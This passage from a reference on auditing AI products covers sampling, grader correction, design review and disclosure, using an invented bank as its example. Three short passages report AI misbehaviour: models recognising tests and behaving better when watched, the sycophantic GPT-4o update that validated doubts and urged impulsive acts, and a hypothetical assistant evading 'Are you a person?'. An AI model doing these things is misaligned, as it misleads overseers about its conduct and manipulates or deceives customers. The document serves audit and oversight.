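| 59 | 0 | just under 5% |
| 59 | 1 | about 7.8% |
| 93 | 1 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 0 | just under 1% |

Published figures are close to these. *AS 2315* gives an example in which 60 cases with no failures adequately support a 5% tolerance. GAO's minimum is 58, for which the formula gives 5.03%. For many tests of controls, GAO accepts 45 cases with no failures. It uses 90% confidence for these tests because its auditors usually have other evidence about the same control. The calculations assume a large population, but GAO advises that a smaller one makes little difference unless the sample is more than a tenth of it.

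The smallest sample can fail a good control, so it is not always the best choice. If reviewers make a mistake in only 1% of cases, a test of 59 cases that allows no failures has about a 45% chance of failing the control. Testing 93 cases and allowing one failure lowers that chance to about 24%. Managers who complain that one mistake ruined their result may have a point, but the time to decide whether to allow for one is before testing.

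Adding cases after finding a failure makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the auditors test 59 cases, find one failure, and test another 34 in the hope of meeting the 93-case rule. A control that really fails 5% of the time then has two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from about 5% to about 7.5%. GAO tells auditors not to assess an extended sample with the original tables, and to consult a sampling specialist before selecting more cases.

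All this presumes that the control does not work until the evidence shows that it does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an AI audit as a hypothesis test and compares its starting assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the bank's auditors instead presumed that the review met its 5% tolerance, they would need seven failures in 59 cases to reject that presumption at a similar level of confidence. With between one and six failures, the sample would not establish whether the control meets the tolerance. An auditor who wants to give the board assurance should start by presuming that the control does not work, and should report an inconclusive result as "not shown to work" rather than "shown not to work".

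### When one failure is enough

Under *AS 2201*, a control can be effective without working every time. An isolated failure within the tolerated failure rate may need only a note to the managers. But *AS 2315* requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of each failure as well as the rate.

A single failure should be a finding if it could cause serious or irreversible harm, or if it breaks a law or promise that allows no exceptions. One unreviewed refusal breaks the bank's promise to review every refusal, even if the failure rate is well within a 5% tolerance. The bank can either fix the gap or stop promising to review them all.

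A single failure can point to others if it was deliberate or has a cause that will recur. If a reviewer entered a colleague's name to make it look as though two people had checked a case, the auditors have to ask which other entries are false. If one refusal bypassed the queue because the customer wrote in Welsh, every customer who writes in Welsh may have the same problem, even though the sample included only one of them.

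No sample can show that a control never fails. Even 299 cases without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1%. If the bank can't accept any unreviewed refusals, its system should block them, and the auditors should test the block and use a program to check every refusal. After testing, the auditors judge separately how serious each finding is and how it affects their overall opinion.

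### Why one pass is not enough for an AI product

Conventional software normally gives the same output for the same input, so an auditor can often test each rule once, but an AI model's output may vary. If ten customers ask "Are you a person?", the assistant might tell nine that it is a machine and give the tenth an evasive answer. One correct answer shows that the assistant can pass, but the auditor needs to know how often it does. COSO similarly expects organisations to rely more on ranges of acceptable error than on a single pass or fail.

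This variation can persist even when the tester keeps everything else the same. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents notice that their stored information is out of date, includes a small experiment that gave each model the same test cases five times. Overall accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points. Possible causes include randomness in how models choose words and the way a supplier's servers group requests, which the bank could not control.

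Repeating each prompt helps, but repeats are not independent cases. If auditors put 100 different prompts to the assistant ten times each, they get 1,000 answers, but an assistant that misunderstands a prompt once will probably misunderstand it again. The intra-prompt correlation measures how much more alike answers to the same prompt are than answers to different prompts. It is 0 when repeats are as informative as new prompts, and 1 when every repeat gives the same result and so adds no information.

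With m repeats per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured pass rate is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If auditors run 100 prompts ten times each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 answers therefore provide about as much information as 182 independent cases (1,000 ÷ 5.5). More repeats would barely help, because at this correlation 100 prompts can never provide more information than 200 independent cases.

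If all 1,000 answers were correct, an auditor who treated them as independent would claim a failure rate below 0.3%. Treating them as 182 independent cases raises that bound to about 1.6%, but this figure depends on the correlation between answers, which auditors can't estimate from results that contain no failures. A more cautious auditor could count each prompt as one case that passes only if all ten answers are correct. If all 100 prompts pass, the bound is just under 3%.

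Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this correlation on two benchmarks in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, mostly by running each question 64 times. It ranged from about 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. The models they tested are now old, and the questions were much harder than a request for a refund, so the bank should measure the correlation in its own assistant. But given these results, it is implausible that auditors can ignore it.

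Mustahsan and colleagues also show that, for a fixed number of runs, testers learn more from new prompts than from repeats. In their example of 400 runs, running 100 prompts four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten prompts 40 times each. The example assumes a correlation of roughly 0.83 between repeats of the same prompt, higher than any they measured, but at 0.5 the reduction would still be about 65%. A few repeats still help testers find out whether a faulty answer appears every time or only occasionally, which can help engineers trace the cause.

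Rewording a prompt does not necessarily create a new test case, because twenty versions of "Please refund my overdraft fee" may all succeed or fail together. The bank's auditors would do better to draw their prompts from the range of requests real customers make.

### When test results expire

Financial auditors can sometimes rely on an old test of an automated control, a practice *AS 2201* calls benchmarking. If a program calculated interest correctly last year, and the auditors verify that nobody has changed it, they may conclude that it still works without repeating the test. They must still test the company's controls over program changes and consider the data the program depends on, such as a table of interest rates.

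According to the standard, benchmarking works especially well for purchased software that is unlikely to change because the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code. But the supplier of a rented AI model may change it without telling the bank. The assistant's behaviour also depends on the bank's instructions and on the documents it looks up, which staff may edit every week.

Auditors should record the model version, instructions, settings and reference documents with every test result. Once any of these changes, the earlier result describes a product that customers no longer use. Auditors need not repeat every test after a small edit to one document, but when the model changes, they should retest whatever the assistant itself does, such as telling customers that it is a machine.

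An update in the middle of the audit period also weakens a sample. If the supplier replaced the model in April, a sample of 59 answers from January to June might include only 30 from the new version. The other 29 aren't evidence of how the new version behaves. If all 30 are clean, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 9.5%, compared with 5% for 59 clean answers.

Evidence about human controls lasts longer because reviewers keep the same screens and training after a model update. However, if the old model made crude errors and the new one makes rarer, more plausible ones, reviewers who caught nearly all the old seeded cases may miss the new errors. Auditors should therefore write new seeded cases that resemble the new model's mistakes.

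### Why auditors also need production records

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it treats customers, just as a reviewer may take more care while an auditor is watching. Adding more test prompts won't solve this, because the model may recognise those too.

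The auditors must therefore also sample production records, meaning conversations with real customers. These records show only what happened, so the auditors still need test prompts for situations that seldom occur, such as emergencies. If the assistant does much better on the tests than in production, the auditors should investigate the difference rather than average the two results.

Production records also don't show whether the assistant acted correctly. Someone has to read each conversation and decide, which is slow when there are 100,000 a month. Many organisations now use another AI model to do this.

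### Correcting for an AI grader's mistakes

An AI grader can read thousands of conversations and flag those in which the assistant seems to have failed. Its results may be quite stable. When an AI grader marked the same transcripts three times in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with images and tools, the measured success rate for each of two models varied by less than two percentage points. But a stable grader can still be wrong, for instance if it misreads the bank's refund rules the same way every time.

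The auditors can measure these mistakes by having people grade some of the same conversations. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged conversations consist of real failures that the grader caught and good conversations that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

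*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders and adds a confidence interval.

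Suppose the grader flags 8% of the bank's conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. That is about 35 real failures in 1,000 conversations. The grader would catch about 32 of them and also flag about 48 good conversations, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

With a tolerance of 5%, this correction turns an apparent failure into an apparent pass, so the auditors need to know how reliable it is. If the grader's specificity were really 92%, the estimated true rate would be zero, and at 97% it would be about 5.7%. If the auditors tested the grader on 200 good conversations and it cleared 190, they could not rule out either specificity. They should therefore report a range that reflects uncertainty about both the grader and the sample, and they may need people to grade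 many more conversations before they can say whether the control meets its tolerance.

The correction becomes less stable as the grader gets worse, because its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, approaches zero. This denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting it alongside any corrected result.

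Fiedler also found that a grader's accuracy can depend heavily on which model's answers it is marking. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model and only 0.09 for answers from another. Correcting one model's results with the grader's error rates on the other could even make the worse model look better, with apparently high confidence. The bank would run a similar risk if it measured its grader on the old version of the assistant and kept using the same correction after an update. The auditors should have people grade a new set of conversations whenever the model changes. If the grader turns out to be poor, 59 randomly chosen conversations read by a knowledgeable person may be better evidence than 10,000 marked by the grader.

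## Auditing design-stage review

Design-stage review takes place before there are any customer conversations to sample. At the invented bank, a panel from outside the product team must assess every material change to the assistant before release, and it can demand alterations or stop the change. A change is material if it could alter the risks to customers, as a new model or a new power would. The assistant had 12 material changes in the year under audit, few enough for the auditors to examine them all.

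### What a review should produce

Suppose one of the changes would let the assistant agree repayment plans with customers who have fallen behind on their credit cards. The panel's record should state the intended use narrowly enough to rule out some uses, for instance "plans of up to six months for customers who have missed one or two payments". It should identify the people affected, including some who never talk to the assistant, such as a partner who shares the household budget. It should also cover foreseeable misuse, such as someone using an ex-partner's phone to agree a plan in that person's name.

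The record also needs to list the product's failure modes, which are the particular ways it could go wrong, and the conditions the product team must meet before release. "Make sure plans are affordable" is too vague to be useful. "The assistant passes customers with irregular incomes to a member of staff" is better because a test can show whether this happens.

Someone must have the power to reject a design at review, and the record should name that person. The auditors should ask whether that person could really use the power. For example, a panel chair whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason not to reject a design. Accountability for the assistant after release is a separate question.

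### SMACTR: one process, two decisions

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, call their pre-release audit procedure SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with a fictional consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

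In the scoping stage, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could harm. They look at similar products but barely examine the system itself. They then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, with help from independent experts and people from groups the product might disadvantage. At this point the photo booth seems harmless, since the worst outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer, but a mistake by the screening tool could contribute to a child's death or separate a family.

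Mapping means finding out who is building the product and how its parts fit together. Raji and colleagues recommend long interviews with engineers and managers, because decisions that each make sense on their own can combine to cause a failure. The auditors also start listing failure modes. Even the booth may not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less usual. For the screening tool, false alarms could overwhelm staff and break up families that might have recovered, while missed cases could leave children in danger. The organisation has to state its values, because an accuracy score can't determine which error matters more.

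During artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents the product team should already have. These include a datasheet, which describes the training data, and a model card, which describes the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. According to the booth's datasheet, about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

The auditors then try to make each product fail. They test the smile detector on images chosen to confuse it and find that it works less well for some under-represented groups. They run a range of profiles through the screening tool to check whether the model has learned biased associations with race or social class. They rate each risk by likelihood and severity.

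In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the organisation's principles and draw up a plan with the engineers. The booth could go ahead after changes such as retraining the model on more varied faces, leaving the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on, and explaining how the booth stores photographs. The screening tool might stall or prove impossible to fix. The consultancy would first have to decide whether such a use is acceptable at all, and whether its team can put the necessary safeguards in place.

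Both cases are invented, so they illustrate how SMACTR could lead to different decisions but don't show that it improves decisions in practice. Raji and colleagues also leave some hard choices to the organisation, such as how similar a product's performance must be across different groups.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" calls its SMACTR framework an internal audit, but much of it is what this reference calls design-stage review. SMACTR's auditors may write missing documents themselves and help plan the repairs. To keep the bank's internal auditors independent, the compliance staff should run SMACTR and the internal auditors should test whether the staff ran it properly.

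### Failure modes and effects analysis

Raji and colleagues draw up the list of failure modes using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering. Engineers go through a design step by step and ask how each step could fail, why, what would happen and what would catch the failure. They then decide which failures to deal with first. The table below shows one row of an invented FMEA for the bank's repayment plans, set out vertically.

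| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | The assistant works out how much the customer can repay each month. |
| Failure mode | It proposes payments that the customer can't afford. |
| Cause | It counts a one-off payment, such as a tax refund, as regular income. |
| Effect | The customer misses payments, pays more charges and ends up with a worse credit record. |
| Existing control | Staff check every plan above £300 a month. |
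| Severity | High |
| Likelihood | Medium: it happened in 4 of 100 test cases. |
| Chance of detection | Low: most customers in difficulty have plans below £300. |
| Action | Ignore income that appears only once in six months, and pass customers with irregular incomes to staff. |
| Condition for release | No unaffordable plans in 299 new test cases. |

Without this exercise, the panel might have accepted the £300 check as a sufficient safeguard. The row shows that the check would miss many of the customers a bad plan would hurt most. The condition is strict enough to keep the plausible failure rate below 1%.

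Many engineers rank failures by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three scores. This can mislead, because a failure that scores 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection gets the same result, 100, as one that scores 2, 10 and 5. The first could ruin someone, while the second might be a frequent nuisance. The auditors should therefore check whether the panel looked at severe failures separately.

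Auditors should also check whether the FMEA changed after testing, as Raji and colleagues recommend. If the entries did not change, the testers may have found nothing new, or nobody may have used their results.

### The design history file

Makers of medical devices keep a design history file, which documents a device's requirements, reviews, tests and changes. Since February 2026, American rules have followed an international standard that calls it a design and development file. Raji and colleagues propose a similar file for algorithms, containing the documents from all five stages, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

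An auditor should be able to trace the condition about irregular incomes in the bank's file back to the FMEA row that prompted it, and forward to the test results, the approval and the released version. If a link is missing, the auditor can't tell whether the team skipped the work or only failed to record it.

Raji and colleagues say that auditors can sometimes require a product team to write missing documents retroactively. These documents may help engineers, but one written in November is poor evidence of what the review panel knew in May. Auditors should check when the document system first saved each file instead of relying on the date on its cover.

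### Testing the bank's reviews

The auditors should begin with the deployment log, where the bank's software records each version that it releases to customers. They can use the log to identify all 12 material changes, including three that the panel did not review before release. The bank's review register lists only the reviews that took place, so auditors who began there would find only the other nine changes.

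Even the log may be incomplete, because the supplier can replace the model without the bank deploying anything, and staff may be able to edit the assistant's instructions on a settings page. The auditors should therefore check the supplier's notices and the history of those instructions as well as the log. They should also read some of the changes that the product team classed as minor, because a team can avoid review by classing a change that way.

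Auditors can find missing assessments by starting with live products, as an audit of the Australian Taxation Office shows. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, counted 43 of the tax office's own AI models in production in May 2024. As of that August, 74% of the tax office's models in production had no completed data ethics assessment. A list of completed assessments would have included only the other 26%. The 74% figure shows that models went into use, or stayed in use, without a completed assessment, but not that any of them harmed taxpayers.

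For each change, the auditors should compare the date of approval with the first day any customer could use it. A pilot counts as a release, because a faulty repayment plan is just as harmful to a customer in a pilot. If the panel approves a change an hour before a launch that the bank has already advertised, the approval is technically on time, but the panel would have found it hard to say no.

The nine reviews produced 20 conditions, all due before release, and the product team met 13 of them in time. To count a condition as met, the auditors need evidence from before the release, such as a test result or a system setting, and not just a box that the product team ticked. The team may have met some of the other seven later, or a senior manager may have waived them in writing. A reasoned waiver is better than an oversight, but the auditors should still report the condition as unmet, since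 customers used the product without that safeguard.

The totals don't show how many changes had a timely review and met every condition. That number is eight of the 12 if all seven unmet conditions belonged to one change, but only two if they belonged to seven different changes. The auditors should report it as well, along with the severity of the problem each unmet condition was meant to prevent.

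Auditors also need to check that the panel reviewed the version that customers received, by comparing the model, instructions, permissions and settings in the review file with those in the deployment log. For example, the panel might have approved an assistant that asked customers to confirm a repayment plan, and an engineer might later have removed that step to shorten the chat.

### Whether reviewers can stop a release

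The auditors should compare the original proposals with what the bank released, looking for any that the panel altered, delayed or stopped. If they find none, the panel may be approving everything, or product teams may have learned to fix problems before the panel sees them or to drop bad ideas early. Withdrawn proposals and interviews with engineers can help distinguish these explanations.

A more direct test is to submit an invented proposal with a serious flaw (a seeded case). The auditors would need the board's agreement and a way to ensure nobody builds the product. Each proposal takes hours of the panel's time, so the auditors could run this test only occasionally, and catching one flaw would not show that the panel catches others.

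Reviewers may notice a problem and still fail to stop a release. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

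Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but the company launched it because users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company had no specific pre-release evaluation for it. The company therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against favourable numbers, with no release condition to settle which should prevail. One of OpenAI's model designers added that the update had launched with a system message (a set of standing instructions) that had unintended effects. A review of the model without those instructions would have missed those effects.

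OpenAI then said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports. An internal auditor could test that promise by finding later releases where testers raised similar concerns and checking what the company did.

### How companies run these reviews

Microsoft sorts products by risk before experts look at them, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements for their product. A product needs a separate "Sensitive Use" review if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

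Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 generative AI cases. It describes the generative AI cases in one place as releases it assessed and in another as cases employees submitted for expert guidance. An auditor would want to know how many of these an expert examined, and whether this happened before release.

The report gives examples of safeguards that teams added before release. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, needs the user's permission before it sends or alters anything. For an image generator, Microsoft tightened a filter to protect children and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. These cases suggest that the review process can change products, although Microsoft chose which cases to describe. Its account of these reviews does not include the number of releases that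 reviewers delayed or stopped.

Some of Microsoft's other statements would make good audit criteria. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the company reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service. An auditor could check this against a list of the models on the service. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it uses its framework for advanced models and identifies a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

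According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, while central risk experts and several other forums review the applications that use them. An auditor would need to trace a product through both processes, because an approved model can create new risks once an application gives it access to a user's email or bank account.

### Meta's automated reviews

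The largest publicly known change to such a programme is at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Using internal documents, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, product teams had needed human assessors' approval before releasing an update. Under the new process, a team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

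Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. However, Allyn and Bond had seen documents in which the company considered automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller answer in a discussion hosted and reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, explaining that people wrote the rules, software applied them, and any issue that the software flagged or the rules didn't cover went to a person.

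Sherman's answer and the news report conflict less than they first appear to. If people write a rule and software applies it to a team's answers, people have decided how to treat that type of product but may not have examined the product itself. The result depends on whether the team answered correctly and whether the system can detect a risk that its rules don't cover. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. The privacy group EPIC argues that assessors need expertise in several fields and an understanding of how people will use a product.

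There is a reasonable case for some automation. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, but with human checks. Software can also apply a simple rule, such as a data retention limit, more consistently than a tired reviewer.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for products, told staff that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cautions that his memo mentioned automated processes rather than AI, and that Meta may have needed fewer people after years of rapid hiring. The affected teams seem to have handled Meta's obligations under a 2019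 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which requires independent privacy audits every other year until 2039.

By March 2026, AI had a larger acknowledged role in reviews. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact questions. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual work to be the fallback. Protti reports "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rates for the old process or the new one. He also doesn't make clear whether experts check every result or only some.

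An internal auditor could measure what the automated process misses. They would draw a random sample of projects that no person had assessed and check the questionnaire answers against the products. Experts would then review the same projects without seeing the automated decisions, and the auditor would count the serious risks that only the experts had found. Human reviewers also miss things, so the auditor should put some projects through the old manual review as well to compare the two processes fairly.

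Even if experts found no missed risks in 299 projects, the true rate could still be nearly 1%. At Meta's scale, that would mean many mistakes, with almost 200 missed risks in every 20,000 automated reviews. The auditor should therefore take separate, larger samples of the projects where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those that affect children.

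## Auditing disclosure

Customers of the invented bank need to know that they are talking to a machine, that software influenced a decision about them, and what the assistant can and can't do. The bank can get one of these disclosures right and the others wrong. It might label the chat window "AI assistant" in large letters, but refuse a refund without mentioning that software drafted the message, and advertise help with "any problem with your account". Auditors therefore need a separate criterion for each disclosure.

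### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), companies that provide AI systems must design them to tell people when they are dealing directly with AI. They must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. For systems on the market before August, the marking duty began on December 2. Companies that use AI systems must disclose deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, and AI-generated content on matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it.

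The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the information must be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and must reach people no later than their first interaction. Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* notes that chatbot providers need not give notice when the use of AI is obvious from the context. If the bank has customers in the EU, it probably counts as the assistant's provider, because it built the product around a rented model and offers it under its own name.

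Article 50 of the AI Act contains no general duty to tell people that AI influenced a decision about them, but the Act does impose this duty for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna point out that the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed various key requirements until December 2027. This duty is one of them. The amendment deferred only a few parts of Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), so auditors should check when each duty takes effect. The EU's data protection law also requires notice of some fully automated decisions.

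New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers software that screens candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using such a tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice can go on the employer's website, in a job posting, or in a letter or email. The employer must also publish a summary of an independent bias audit done within the past year.

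Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees about AI in employment decisions. But *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that by June the state had postponed its rules on how to do so. Employers there must give notice but have no detailed instructions on when to give it or what to include.

### Four tests of a notice

Auditors can test whether each disclosure appears on every route into the product, whether it appears in time, whether users notice and understand it, and whether it is true. The table shows how these tests might apply to the bank.

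| Test | The customer is talking to a machine | Software influenced a decision | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Open sessions on every channel and look for the notice. | Check refusals sent by chat, email and letter. | Check the help pages, advertisements and the assistant's own answers. |
| In time | It appears before the customer's first message. | It arrives with the decision, while the customer can still dispute it. | It appears before the customer relies on the assistant for the task. |
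| Understood | Customers can say whether a person or a machine answered. | Customers can say what the software did and how to challenge the result. | Customers can say which tasks need a member of staff. |
| True | The label changes when staff take over the chat, and changes back afterwards. | The notice matches the records of who or what made the decision. | The assistant performs as well as the bank claims. |

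To find every route to the assistant, the auditors should start with technical records of which websites, apps and phone lines connect to it, because the product team's list may omit an old version of the app or a website run by another company. They should also try different devices, a screen reader and a link that opens an earlier conversation, since customers who arrive through such a link may skip the welcome screen.

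The bank's notice about a decision needs particular care. "A member of staff made this decision" would be misleading if the assistant drafted the refusal and a reviewer only approved it. "Our assistant drafted this decision and a member of staff checked it" is more accurate, but only if the check took place, so the auditors have to compare the wording with the review log.

### Testing each channel separately

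Suppose customers reach the assistant through five equally busy channels: the bank's website, its app, a phone line, a messaging service and the website of a partner shop that offers the bank's credit card. The auditors open 60 sessions on each channel and check whether customers learn at the start that they are dealing with a machine. They find six failures on the partner's website and none on the other four channels.

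| Channel | Sessions | Failures | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the bank's four channels | 60 | 0 | 0% | about 4.9% |
| Partner's website | 60 | 6 | 10% | about 19% |
| All five together | 300 | 6 | 2% | about 3.9% |

The combined result is within a 5% tolerance, even after allowing for sampling error, but the 10% failure rate on the partner's website exceeds it. With 20,000 conversations a month on each channel, about 2,000 customers a month would miss the notice, most of them probably on the partner's website. If the notice were equally likely to fail on any channel, the chance of all six failures occurring on the same channel would be about 1 in 3,800.

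The cause may be narrower still. All six failures might have occurred on one type of phone because the partner's cookie banner covers the notice on small screens. In that case, customers with that phone may never see the notice.

If the partner's website handled only 1% of conversations, a simple random sample of 300 would include about three from that site and could miss the problem. The auditors should therefore draw a separate sample from each channel and set a tolerance for each. Any overall failure rate should weight each channel's rate by its share of conversations.

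Requiring a sample with no failures from every channel makes a good notice more likely to fail the audit. If the notice failed 1% of the time on every channel, the auditors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure in the 300 sessions. If the bank can accept that rate, the auditors should plan larger samples that allow a few failures.

### Testing comprehension

Checking sessions shows only whether the notice appeared. To find out whether people noticed and understood it, the auditors can run a comprehension test. They recruit people who resemble the bank's customers, including some who use screen readers or find English difficult, and give them an ordinary task such as asking for a refund. The participants should not know beforehand that the test concerns the notice, or they will look for it.

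Afterwards, the auditors ask an open question such as "Who or what answered you?" They can follow it with more specific questions, but not ones that reveal the answer, such as "Did you see the notice saying that this was a machine?" If the participant was refused a refund, they might ask who made the decision and how the participant would challenge it. To test whether participants understand what the assistant can do, they can describe several tasks and ask which ones it could complete.

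Auditors can measure the notice's effect by giving half the participants, chosen at random, a version without it. If 90% of those with the notice say they dealt with a machine, and 85% of those without it say the same, most people understand but the notice adds little. If the figures were 60% and 55%, the notice would add just as little, and many customers would be mistaken. The criterion should therefore set a minimum for how many people understand, and the bank can use the comparison to help decide whether to redesign the notice. The auditors should use a test copy of the assistant, so that no real customer loses a notice the law requires.

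A participant may understand a notice without acting on it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-generated messages about public policies. Labelling the messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If the bank relies on its notice to make customers check what the assistant tells them, the auditors also need to test whether it does. They could have the test copy give a wrong repayment figure and count how many participants check it.

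### Measuring a marketing claim

Workado sold software that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose content (random guessing would score about 50%).

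The FTC explained that the developers had trained or fine-tuned the model only to classify academic writing. Workado had told customers that it used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The company settled the case, and the FTC's final order forbids it to advertise the software's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

An auditor should start with the exact words of a claim and work out what would have to be true, because a high score on academic texts would not have supported a claim about all types of text. If the bank advertises that its assistant "answers 98% of questions correctly", the auditors need to establish which questions the bank counted, who judged the answers and which version of the assistant gave them. If the assistant passes 40% of questions to staff and the bank left those out, it answers about 59% of all questions correctly (0.60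 × 0.98).

The auditors then draw a random sample of the questions the claim covers, and people who know the bank's rules mark the answers. To support a claim of 98% accuracy with 95% confidence, they would need 149 correct answers in a row, or a larger sample with a few errors. A much smaller sample can be enough to refute the claim. An assistant that was right 98% of the time would get five or more of 20 independent questions wrong only about once in 26,000 such tests.

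### New York City's hiring law

Reviewers can easily check disclosures and miss what is wrong with them. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's office examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Its audit, published in December 2025, covered the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025.

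Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company could account for several potential violations, so they don't show that half the companies broke the law. The city also hadn't fully investigated them.

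The state auditors had in effect reperformed the city's review. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they blamed the difference in results on the department's failure to follow its own procedures. The department had an enforcement workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Cunningham and Witt take the difference as a sign that the department's criteria did not cover all the law's requirements. Counting completed reviews would not have revealed the problem, because the department had completed all 32.

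The state auditors also tested the complaints system, because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. They called 311, the city's public information line, with test complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why. Because so many test calls failed to reach the department, the low number of complaints was poor evidence of compliance.

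The department's choice of companies was also a problem. It took its 32 from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had posted bias audits, which left out employers that used hiring software but posted no audits. To find such employers, the state auditors searched recent federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that the law might cover.

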